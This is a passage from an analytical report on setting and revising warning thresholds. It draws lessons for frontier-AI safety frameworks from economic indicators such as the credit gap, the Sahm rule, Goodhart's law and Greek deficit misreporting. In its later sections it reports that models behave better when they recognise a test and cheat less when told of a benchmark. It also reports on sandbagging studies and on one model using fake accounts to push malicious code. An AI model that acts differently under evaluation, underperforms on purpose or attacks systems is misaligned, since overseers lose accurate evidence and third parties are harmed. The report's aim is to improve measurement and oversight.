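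Whether those alarms were false depends on the standard used to judge them. Edge and Meisenzahl compare each one with the final estimate of the gap, but the buffer exists to prepare banks for crises. On the Basel Committee's figures, the US gap averaged more than 7 points in each of the five years before the 2007 crisis. Judged by whether a crisis followed, an alarm in 2003 was not wrong, though it was early and expensive. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, an article defending the indicator, argues that some critics misread the buffer's purpose, and that the gap has been a robust single warning sign across many countries and crises. Anyone who sets an AI threshold should decide in advance which standard will apply. Comparing a reading with later estimates takes months, while comparing it with actual disasters could take decades.

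Regulators dealt with the errors by keeping the formula advisory. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) calls this approach "guided discretion", in which officials start from the indicator and then apply judgement to a wider set of evidence. They must publish the gap regularly and explain their decisions, but they need not give the gap the most weight. They announce buffer increases up to 12 months ahead, whereas reductions take effect at once. The 2010 guidance concluded that data revisions were not a major obstacle because the indicator was only a starting point. Edge and Meisenzahl were less reassured, because officials who saw a false signal of growing risk in late 2001 might have raised the buffer despite the recession, to prepare for losses.

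The Basel Committee's current text, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), keeps this structure and adds an option for authorities to require some buffer even in normal times, so that they can release it after a sudden shock. An AI developer could likewise keep a basic level of safeguards regardless of the readings, which would make a late or missed signal less harmful.

### A recession trigger meant to be automatic

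The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler threshold in 2019. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the average US unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous year. Sahm wanted the signal to trigger automatic payments to households because legislatures tend to act late.

The design avoids two of the problems that made estimates of the output gap unreliable. It compares unemployment with its own recent low, so nobody has to estimate the natural rate. The unemployment rate also comes out soon after the month ends and changes little afterwards, mainly through new seasonal adjustments. The rule has signalled every US recession since 1970, usually a few months after the recession began, so it detects recessions early but does not predict them. The figures published at the time also triggered it in late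 1976, during an expansion.

The July 2024 figures triggered the Sahm rule again. Unemployment had been 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent in the latest three months, an average of 4.13. That was 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6, and the rule's threshold is 0.5. But the economy kept growing through the rest of the year. Part of the rise in unemployment came from more people looking for work, not from layoffs, and Sahm said at the time that the country was not in a recession. Her original proposal was for the rule to trigger payments worth 0.7 percent of GDP, so an automatic programme would have sent out roughly $200 billion.

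Better data would not have prevented this false alarm. The rate had risen, but a rise of that size no longer meant what it had in earlier decades. A threshold on an AI benchmark could fail in the same way if the link between the score and real danger changed.

### Counting false alarms against true ones

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998) offered a method for choosing a threshold from past data. They studied 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. An indicator gave a signal in any month when it passed its threshold, and they counted the signal as correct if a currency crisis followed within 24 months. Every month then belongs in one of four boxes:

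| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm months with a false signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a true signal. An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of 1, and a useful one has a lower ratio. Each indicator's threshold was set at the value that made this ratio smallest.

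The best indicator was the real exchange rate (a currency's value adjusted for prices at home and abroad), with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.19. It gave a signal in about a twentieth of ordinary months but in only about a quarter of the months before a crisis, so it missed about three-quarters of the months it should have flagged. Minimising the ratio tends to produce high thresholds, because only extreme readings are almost never false alarms. High thresholds are a poor choice if a missed crisis does far more harm than a false alarm.

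Costs can be brought in with a short calculation. Let p be the probability of danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the decision-maker should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. This assumes that acting prevents all of the harm from the danger. If acting would prevent only half of it, the ratio falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

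The odds of danger after a signal equal the odds before it divided by the noise-to-signal ratio, so a signal with a lower ratio raises p more. If p is 2% beforehand, a signal with a ratio of 0.19 raises it to 9.7%, which is high enough to justify acting when M is 20 times F. A signal with a ratio of 0.5 raises it to only 3.9%, which is too low.

### Thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks also say that certain capabilities will trigger stronger safeguards, but they rarely put numbers on them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that three large developers had in force in July 2026. These are the thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research:

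| Developer | Version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", if automation plausibly explains much of it |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Use of the model "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months |

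METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's pace, about twice the historical rate, is almost exactly at the company's April threshold, and its plausible range extends well above and below it. The estimate therefore can't settle whether the company has crossed the threshold. The policy would have to specify how likely a crossing must be before it counts.

The frameworks contain some safety margins. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it reaches a critical capability level. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the test threshold and the dangerous level.

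Developers also create a margin by treating a threshold as crossed unless tests rule it out. Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it had. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about GPT-5. In effect, both companies acted on a fairly low probability of danger, although neither said how low.

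A fixed threshold without an error range gives less protection. Anthropic ran trials of how much its models improved people's work on biological protocols, with a threshold of a twofold improvement set in advance. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the scores had no published confidence intervals, so the rise towards 2 and the later fall may both be noise.

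*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer can't calculate a margin without a stated risk tolerance and a quantitative threshold. But the paper found that none of 12 developers stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and that 8 scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds.

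### A proposed common threshold

Anterola and colleagues suggest minimum thresholds that every company would share and outsiders could check. For automated AI research, a company would cross the threshold if its progress ran at five times the old trend for at least three months. They measure progress as the gain in a capability index, such as Epoch's, between two of the company's leading models, divided by the time between them.

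They treat this as roughly equivalent to Anthropic's doubling, since a year at twice the normal pace and three months at five times the normal pace both yield 12 extra months of progress. But the five-fold threshold requires more advanced AI, so it would usually be reached later. They present it as a minimum that companies could improve on.

The test case was Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4. Modest errors don't matter here because the ratio is far below the threshold of five, but they would matter closer to it. Five times the baseline is about 20 points in three months. If each model's score had an error of 2 points, the ratio over that period would have an error of about 0.7, and a reading of 4.5 would be hard to tell from one of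 5.5.

The baseline has to stay fixed, because a trend that is continually refitted to include recent acceleration might never show a break. The test also measures only past progress. By the time it is met, the company has already made 15 months of normal progress in three months, and the newest model has not yet contributed to the next one.

For cyberattacks, the lowest proposed threshold uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It is met when the lower confidence bound on a model's rate of completing the whole attack is above zero. Anterola and colleagues chose a bound so that the result would not depend on one lucky run. But with the method they specify, any success puts the lower bound above zero, so one lucky run is still enough to meet the threshold. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower bound of 0.3%.

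Requiring a lower bound above 5% would fix this. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts, which gives a lower bound of 2.5%, so it would not cross the threshold. Mythos Preview would, with six of ten and a lower bound of 26%. But using the lower bound means waiting for strong evidence of danger before acting, which makes sense only if false alarms are worse than missed dangers. If missed dangers are worse, the upper bound matters, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 31%. The evaluation also needs a fixed computing budget, since a model that fails with 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes) may succeed with more.

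For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not yet support a usable number.

### Trip wires or prompts for assessment

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise against treating indicators as trip wires, because it is hard to specify a meaningful threshold in advance, people dispute its significance when a system crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues consider indicators useful for "structuring ongoing assessment and building shared vocabulary".

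The Sahm rule, which uses rises in unemployment to detect recessions, gave a false signal in 2024. A government committed to a fixed response would have spent a great deal of money on a recession that wasn't happening, yet a brief look at why unemployment had risen was enough to raise doubts. This supports using a threshold to trigger a review rather than a fixed response.

Their evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI passed one milestone after another and policy hardly changed, that may be because nobody had promised to act. Discretion works only if someone uses it, and developers have commercial reasons not to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development, and commitments that had weakened over time without a clear explanation. An explicit threshold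 at least makes such weakening visible. A framework that promises little is also hard to violate, which limits the effect of California's power to fine companies up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

The disagreement narrows when the trigger and the response are treated as separate questions. Sarma and colleagues reject committing to a particular response, but they do recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. Bank regulators found a workable compromise in which officials may depart from the formula but must publish it and explain why they departed. An AI developer could commit to a default response, a deadline for the decision and a named person who must justify any departure in writing. This would preserve the judgement that would have helped in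 2024, while requiring someone to justify inaction.

### Calculating an alert level

The danger level is the capability at which existing safeguards would no longer be adequate. The alert level is the reading at which action has to start, and it should be lower for two reasons. Capability keeps growing while the reading is in preparation and while the response takes effect, and the reading may be too low. The formula below is derived here from the cost rule and from the delays and errors described earlier; it does not come from the economic or AI literature. Measured in doublings of the time horizon,

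alert level = danger level − (lag + response time) / doubling time − z × error

The error is the standard deviation of the estimate, in doublings. The number z is the margin in standard deviations, and it depends on the ratio of M to F. If M is 20 times F, the decision-maker should act once the probability of danger reaches 4.8%. A normally distributed quantity has a 4.8% chance of being more than 1.67 standard deviations above its estimate, so z is 1.67.

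Suppose the danger level is a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. The reading is 60 days old when it arrives, the response takes 90 days, the doubling time is 110 days and the error is half a doubling. All these inputs are illustrative, and the danger level is invented. Over the combined 150 days, capability grows by 150 / 110, or 1.36 doublings. The margin for error is 1.67 × 0.5, or 0.83 doublings. The alert level is therefore 2.2 doublings below 160 hours, which is about 35 hours.

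Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the example | Alert level |
|---|---|
| None | 35 hours |
| Doubling time of 131 days | 41 hours |
| Doubling time of 165 days | 48 hours |
| Missed danger 5 times as costly as a false alarm | 44 hours |
| Missed danger 100 times as costly | 28 hours |
| Response takes 180 days | 20 hours |
| Error of one doubling | 20 hours |

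The three doubling times for recent models come from METR's successive sets of tasks. Revising the trend alone therefore moves the trigger from 48 hours to 35, with no change in the danger. This would already affect a decision, because GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is above the 35-hour level and below the 48-hour one.

A developer can avoid moving the alert level with every revision by counting uncertainty about the trend as part of the total error. If doubling times of 110 and 165 days are equally likely, growth over 150 days is 1.14 doublings, give or take 0.23. Combining that uncertainty with the measurement error raises the total error from 0.50 to 0.55 doublings, which puts the alert level at 39 hours. The developer could leave it there until the evidence about the trend changed substantially.

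The cost ratio is the most controversial input, but it affects the alert level less than response time does. Estimates of harm are very rough. Anterola and colleagues, for instance, start from worldwide cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Yet raising the cost ratio M/F from 5 to 100 lowers the alert level by about 38%, while doubling the response time lowers it by about 43%. Two people who disagree about how bad a disaster would be may still agree on roughly where to set the alert level, and both should want a faster response.

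Extreme values of M are a problem because the required probability approaches zero as M grows, so the developer would act whatever the reading. Sarma and colleagues warn that pointing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any precaution, and that the losses from excessive caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are diffuse and easy to overlook. F should include those losses. If the recommended action is then the same for every plausible reading, the developer should take it and stop presenting the decision as a response to an indicator.

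An alert level also has to lie within the range that a test can measure. METR considers its January 2026 tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so they could not support an alert level of 35 or 48 hours. Before adopting either level, a developer would need to check that METR's newer set of longer tasks is accurate at that length. If the error at that length is one doubling instead of half a doubling, the alert level falls to 20 hours. When the best model exceeds what any available test can measure, the developer should assume the model has crossed the alert level until other evidence rules that out.

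### Separate levels for testing, tightening and relaxing

Testing many models against a single threshold makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose ten models each have a true horizon one doubling below the threshold. With a standard error of half a doubling, each model has a 2.3% chance of a reading above the threshold, and the chance that at least one does is about 21%.

Using two levels reduces this problem. The developer runs more tests at the lower level and imposes restrictions only at the higher one. The cost rule gives both levels. If extra testing costs a tenth as much as restricting a model, M is 200 times F for testing, z is 2.58 and the testing level is 25 hours. Suppose the tests take two weeks and halve the error. The extra delay lowers the restriction level slightly, but the smaller error raises it by more, so it rises from 35 hours to 43. The developer can then wait for a longer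 horizon before imposing restrictions, without accepting more risk.

The developer also needs a lower threshold for lifting restrictions. If a model's true horizon is exactly 43 hours, half of all readings will fall below the threshold for action, and a developer that followed each reading would keep imposing and lifting restrictions. If it lifted them only when a reading fell below 30 hours, half a doubling lower, only 2.3% of readings would lift them wrongly. A much wider gap between the two thresholds would make the restrictions almost permanent.

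Unlike credit, the capability of the best AI models seldom falls, so restrictions should usually end because safeguards have improved rather than because the reading has dropped. Better safeguards raise the danger level, and the alert level rises in proportion. If new protections made a 320-hour horizon as safe as 160 hours is now, restrictions would start at about 85 hours. The evidence for relaxing them would then come from tests of the safeguards, much as bank regulators look beyond the credit gap when they release the buffer.

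### When a revision undoes a crossing

Sooner or later, a developer will restrict a model and then learn that the reading was too high. Suppose the reading is 50 hours, above the 43-hour level for restricting, and the testers then find a mistake like the one METR fixed in March 2026, whose correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about 17%. The corrected reading is 41 hours. That would not have justified restrictions at the start, but it is still above the 30-hour level for relaxing them, so they stay until the next reading or their expiry date. If the corrected reading were 25 hours, the developer should lift the restrictions promptly.

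The policy should specify in advance which vintage of the indicator counts. The first published value should be enough to start a response, since waiting for revisions uses up the time that the alert level was designed to save. The developer should then use the latest value to decide whether to continue the response. If a value was revised because the set of tasks changed, rather than to correct a mistake, it measures something different, so the developer should recalculate the danger and alert levels on the new scale before comparing the value with them.

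A revision can also show that a model had already crossed the threshold without anyone noticing. The UK's AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, and a later evaluation found that it did so in six. If the threshold had been five, only the later evaluation would have shown that the model crossed it, perhaps after the model's release. The developer should then respond at once and check what happened in the meantime, including whether anyone misused the model and whether other models were cleared on the same faulty evidence.

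A later reversal of a threshold crossing doesn't prove that the decision to act was wrong. If the policy is to act at a 4.8% probability of danger, most alarms that barely reach that level will be false, and the developer accepted this when it chose the cost ratio. Reviewers should ask whether the decision followed the rule given the data available at the time. Repeated reversals, however, suggest that the error is larger than the formula assumed. Correcting the assumed error lowers the alert level and produces even more false alarms, so a developer that can't tolerate them has to improve its measurements, shorten its response time or admit that it understated the cost of false alarms.

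## What if the organisations and systems being measured influence the readings?

The weight K, the growth factors for late reports and the alert level all allow for readings that are too high or too low, but they assume that the errors are accidental and unrelated to the decision. That assumption is reasonable for a survey of shops, but less reasonable for a developer's capability scores, since a high score can delay the developer's own product, or for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

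### Two warnings from monetary policy

In the 1970s central banks tried to steer the economy by targeting the money supply, because past data showed that it moved with incomes and prices. The best-known warning about this approach is in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper Charles Goodhart presented in 1975 while he was an economist at the Bank of England. Oil prices, property prices and interest rates had swung sharply in 1973 and 1974, so Goodhart thought it natural for old relationships to weaken somewhat. But these relationships seemed to break down most for the measures of money that central banks had chosen as targets.

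Under Goodhart's law, a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control the economy (Goodhart, 2006). Goodhart meant this as a throwaway joke, but the mechanism behind it is simple. If a central bank limits one kind of deposit, banks and their customers have a reason to use another kind. The total for the limited deposit then grows more slowly while people borrow and spend as before.

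The economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A relationship estimated from past data depends on what people expected at the time, and a new policy changes what they expect. Lucas's main example was the link between inflation and unemployment, which a simple version writes as

unemployment = natural rate − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

The 0.5 is illustrative. As long as people expect 2 percent inflation, raising it to 6 percent lowers unemployment by 2 points, and a statistician studying those years will find a dependable trade-off. Once people expect 6 percent, the last term is zero, so unemployment returns to its natural rate while inflation stays at 6 percent.

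Both arguments hold even if nobody falsifies a figure. A benchmark can be a good guide to general ability until developers train for it, and so can a count of reported incidents be for harm until reports lead to fines. In such cases, past data will make the indicator look more useful than it will be once officials act on it.

### Greece's deficit figures

Sometimes the organisation that reports a number also has a stake in it. EU governments report their own budget deficits to Eurostat, and a deficit above 3 percent of GDP can start a disciplinary procedure. This is how the published figures for Greece changed, in percent of GDP:

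| Date of figure | Deficit for 2008 | Deficit for 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 5.0 | 3.7 (planned) |
| October 2009 | 7.7 | 12.5 (planned) |
| Early 2010 | | 12.75 |
| April 2010 | | 13.6 |
| November 2010 | | 15.4 |

The first two 2009 figures come from the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), the third from a decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, and the last two from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision*.

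Misreporting does not explain the whole jump from 3.7 to 12.5 percent. The first figure was only a plan, and the Commission attributes the change to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. The revision for 2008 is clearer evidence of misreporting, because that year was already over when Eurostat validated the 5.0 percent figure.

Every revision was upwards. Eurostat (2010) expected a further revision of 0.3 to 0.5 points when it published the 13.6 percent figure, but the actual revision was 1.8 points. Random errors would have partly cancelled out, but these accumulated because they had a common cause. The Commission found that the Greek statistical institute was not independent of the finance ministry, that offices exchanged some data by phone, and that this left the figures open to "political pressures and electoral cycles". It also found ordinary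 statistical weaknesses, so not every error was deliberate.

In 2004 Eurostat reported that Greece had misreported its figures on 11 issues. Over the next five years it made 10 visits and published 5 formal reservations about the data. But the rules assumed that governments would cooperate in good faith. According to the European Commission, the rules did not provide for deliberate misreporting or give Eurostat the power to audit.

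Eurostat received audit powers in 2010. In October it left Greece out of its regular release, so it published no totals for the euro area or the EU. The Greek figures came out in November and raised government debt for 2009 from 115.1 to 126.8 percent of GDP. Agence Europe's *First "reliable" Greek statistics in five years* (2010) reports that Eurostat calculated them with its new powers. An AI registry that adds up companies' own reports would have the same weakness as the EU totals, because one unreliable contributor can make the whole sum unreliable.

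### When a developer controls the evidence

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of an outsider measuring a developer from within. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment and controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline data requests and redact any non-public information.

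METR's plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace is wide, and even the public evidence leaves considerable uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the narrower range of 1.5 to 2.8 for benchmark scores covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the benchmark estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

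Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that might narrow the range. The redacted material included forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible because such details would be valuable to competitors. METR saw the evidence before it was redacted, so the redactions didn't change its estimate, but they do prevent anyone else from checking how METR weighed that evidence.

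A check that is never completed is harder to allow for. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Nobody outside the company therefore knows what it would have shown.

A company that controls the evidence can also choose how to word its public claims. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its policy calls for more safeguards at roughly a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers from that version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators.

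The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the error in any such measurement. Readers got a "no" when the evidence was almost evenly balanced. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic also sets that threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to it among recent policy changes.

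None of this shows which way a developer's figures are biased. A company may want its progress to look fast to investors and slow to regulators, and Anthropic's chief executive had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors. A user who knew the direction of the bias could at least adjust for it.

### The cost of a candid incident report

With incident reports the direction is easier to guess. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company C, in legal fees, lost customers and closer scrutiny. If it stays silent, there is a probability q that the incident comes out anyway, and that costs P. Looking only at its own costs, the company reports when

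C < q × P

If C is $10 million and P is $50 million, reporting pays only when the chance of exposure is above 20%. That chance can be low for AI incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached after its models' break-ins had not noticed anything. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins anyway, so companies don't decide on this calculation alone, but a registry shouldn't depend on every company reporting incidents against its financial interest.

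Disclosing an incident can disrupt the work of even a public body with nothing to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around the start of October. A company in the same position might have to pause a product, or face an investigation, as OpenAI did after it reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU.

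A company can also avoid the dilemma by not searching its records. Where a legal deadline starts at discovery, it then has nothing to report. If governments tighten the rules when counts rise, C is highest when the situation is most alarming, so the undercount grows just when officials most need the number. A growth factor estimated in calmer times will not correct it.

### Models that recognise tests

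The third source of bias is the model itself. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and one that does believe it may still behave normally, so the effect on an indicator depends on how much the behaviour changes.

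There is little evidence on this so far. In Anthropic's own audits, signs that the model thought it was in a test were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness of being tested changes behaviour, or in which direction.

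*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an estimate from a small experiment. peralice put models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line telling them it was part of a benchmark. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

| Model | Cheating rate, not told | Cheating rate, told |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
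| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

These figures show why more data would not help. Suppose a tester wants to know how often Fable 5.2 cheats when nobody mentions a test, but every run includes the extra line. The average squared error of the result is

bias² + (variance of one run) / n

where n is the number of runs. The bias is 7 − 34, or −27 points.

| Runs | Random error (standard deviation) | Likely 95% range | Bias |
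|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 points | 2–12% | −27 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 5.4–8.6% | −27 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 6.5–7.5% | −27 points |

Doing a hundred times as many runs makes the random error ten times smaller but doesn't change the bias. The extra runs can even do harm, because a narrow range around 7% looks like strong evidence. The formula for K would then give the reading nearly full weight because its random error is small.

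The bias also distorts the trend, because the newer model reacts to the extra line far more than the older one does. From one version to the next, the cheating rate fell by 23 points in runs without the line and by 46 points in runs with it, so half of the apparent 46-point improvement comes from that stronger reaction.

AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested in AISI's August scenario, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree over whether this is because of better training or because the models were aware of the test. An indicator based on the scenario would improve in both cases.

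Capability scores are probably less exposed to this influence, since a model has to underperform on purpose to lower them. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's findings from December 2025. Models could underperform deliberately when asked, but AISI had no evidence of them doing so unprompted. These findings are a year old and predate the current models.

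### Remedies and their limits

The Greek case suggests that measurers need a right to inspect as well as independence. Eurostat was independent throughout, but Greece's figures became credible only after Eurostat could audit them. METR is in Eurostat's earlier position because its access depends on the company's consent, and it acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. A legal right to inspect would remove the pressure to avoid such criticism.

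Outside reviewers are still useful without one. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case, partly because its staff survey was too small and poorly framed to show much. Staff impressions can be far off. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anyone who used that number to estimate how fast the models improve, which is a different question, would have been wrong by a factor of six. However, independent testing doesn't stop models from recognising tests, and the 96% came from a test by AISI, which is independent.

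Using several indicators helps to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If n indicators have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average, as a share of a single indicator's error, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging four indicators with unrelated errors halves the error of a single indicator. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four reduces the error only to 79%, and adding more can't bring it below 71%. Training for benchmarks can correlate their errors, so ten benchmarks that developers all train for are less useful than one benchmark plus a sample of real work. It also makes sense to keep some indicators out of any rule. If a score that triggers restrictions stops rising while similar scores that trigger nothing keep rising, someone is probably holding the first one down.

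Random audits are good at detecting common misreporting but can easily miss rare events. If a company has misclassified 5% of its records, an auditor who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Anthropic's July search found six break-ins among 141,006 runs, and a random audit of 10,000 runs would have had only a 36% chance of including any of them. The later search covered 481 million transcripts and seven known break-ins, so an audit of the same size would have had only about a 1 in 6,900 chance of including any. To find such rare events, auditors would have to sample the riskiest records more heavily and draw them from a complete list, which Anthropic did not have in July.

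A safe harbour, which legally protects companies that report early, lowers C. If it removed $6 million of the $10 million in the example, reporting would pay off at an 8% chance of exposure instead of 20%. But a safe harbour can't protect a company from losing customers, and it could weaken the incentive to prevent harm if it covered the incident as well as the report. A narrower version would bar regulators from using a prompt report as evidence but leave the company liable for the damage. It would apply only to companies that regularly search their own records.

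Keeping test items secret makes it harder to train for them, but a model can still recognise the style of a test it has never seen. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tasks, and METR had to remove or redefine about a third of its original tasks. Publishing items once they are retired would allow some of this outside checking.

### Central banks face reacting subjects too

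Central banks have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique are about people who react to policy, and economists responded by building expectations into their models. This part of their experience also applies to AI. Anyone who proposes an AI threshold should ask how developers will respond to it, and should expect relationships estimated before it was introduced to weaken.

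But households and firms react to the interest rate and have little influence over how inflation is measured. One shop's prices barely move the index, and no shop sets its prices to change the published figure. In AI, a handful of companies supply much of the data and have a large stake in what it shows, so Greece is a closer parallel than ordinary monetary policy. A model may also behave differently when it is being measured, whereas a price is the same whether or not a statistician records it.

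AI testers have an advantage over central banks, which cannot rerun 1974 with a different monetary target. A tester can give the same model the same task twice and change only the signs that it is a test, as peralice did. Developers could publish the difference in results for every new model. This would be a minimum estimate of the bias, because a model may behave as if it is being tested even when nothing in the prompt mentions a test.

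## How should indicators be published and revised?

Publishers can't remove most of the errors in an AI indicator, but they can tell users how large the errors tend to be, when corrections will come and what the earlier figures were. Statistical offices and central banks have done this for decades. The US jobs figures of 2025 and 2026 were a public test of their methods, which held up better than trust in the numbers did.

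### Keeping old vintages

*A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) explains how the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia reconstructed old vintages of US data. The resulting real-time data set contains, for every quarter since late 1965, the figures an analyst could have looked up at the time. Assistants copied most of them from old printed publications, and the team left out each value until it knew its publication date. After eight years, the team was still looking for some of the money-supply figures, according to *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001).

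Keeping only the first and latest values would have hidden large revisions to the estimate of US growth for early 1977. The first estimate was 5.2 percent. The figure rose to 7.5 percent within three months and 9.6 percent by late 1980, and it did not fall below 6 percent until an overhaul of the accounts in late 1985. By 2000 it was 5.0 percent, close to the first estimate.

The archive is most useful for judging past decisions, such as those of 1992, when the US recovery looked much weaker than it did in later data. In October 1992 the published growth rate for the second quarter of that year was 1.5 percent, and by 2000 it had been revised to 4.0 percent.

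Data revisions can change individual forecasts a lot while barely affecting their typical error. Croushore and Stark ran a simple forecasting model on real-time data and again on revised data, and the typical errors were 2.38 and 2.40 percentage points. But with the data available in May 1975, the model predicted that output would shrink by 3.0 percent over the next year, while with revised data it predicted growth of 1.3 percent.

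Whenever the St. Louis Fed updates a series in its public database, it now automatically stores the previous version in its ALFRED archive, according to FRED Blog's *Happy birthday, vintage data! Discover econ history with FRASER and ALFRED*. An AI publisher that starts now can do the same at almost no cost, so that no one has to spend eight years reconstructing old versions later.

### Revisions on a timetable

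The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that counts jobs, revises its monthly figure in stages. According to the Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026), the BLS surveys 121,000 businesses and government agencies and has a little over 55% of the responses when it publishes its first estimate. It has about 91% for the second estimate a month later and over 93% for the third. These monthly revisions mainly add late reports.

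The BLS also adjusts the figures once a year to match tax records that cover about 97 percent of workers. This benchmark revision corrects errors that late survey responses cannot fix, such as an unrepresentative sample or a wrong guess about how many firms have opened and closed. The BLS has done this since 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces its release dates in advance, so that users don't have to wonder whether it timed the release of bad news. It also publishes a table of the first, second and third jobs estimates for every month since 1979, which users can consult to see how much estimates tend to change. By the bureau's figures, the average absolute change from the first to the third estimate was 61,000 jobs up to 2003 and has been 51,000 since then.

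The Bureau of Labor Statistics could avoid most of its monthly revisions by waiting two months to publish, but it publishes sooner because users want the earliest possible look at the labour market.

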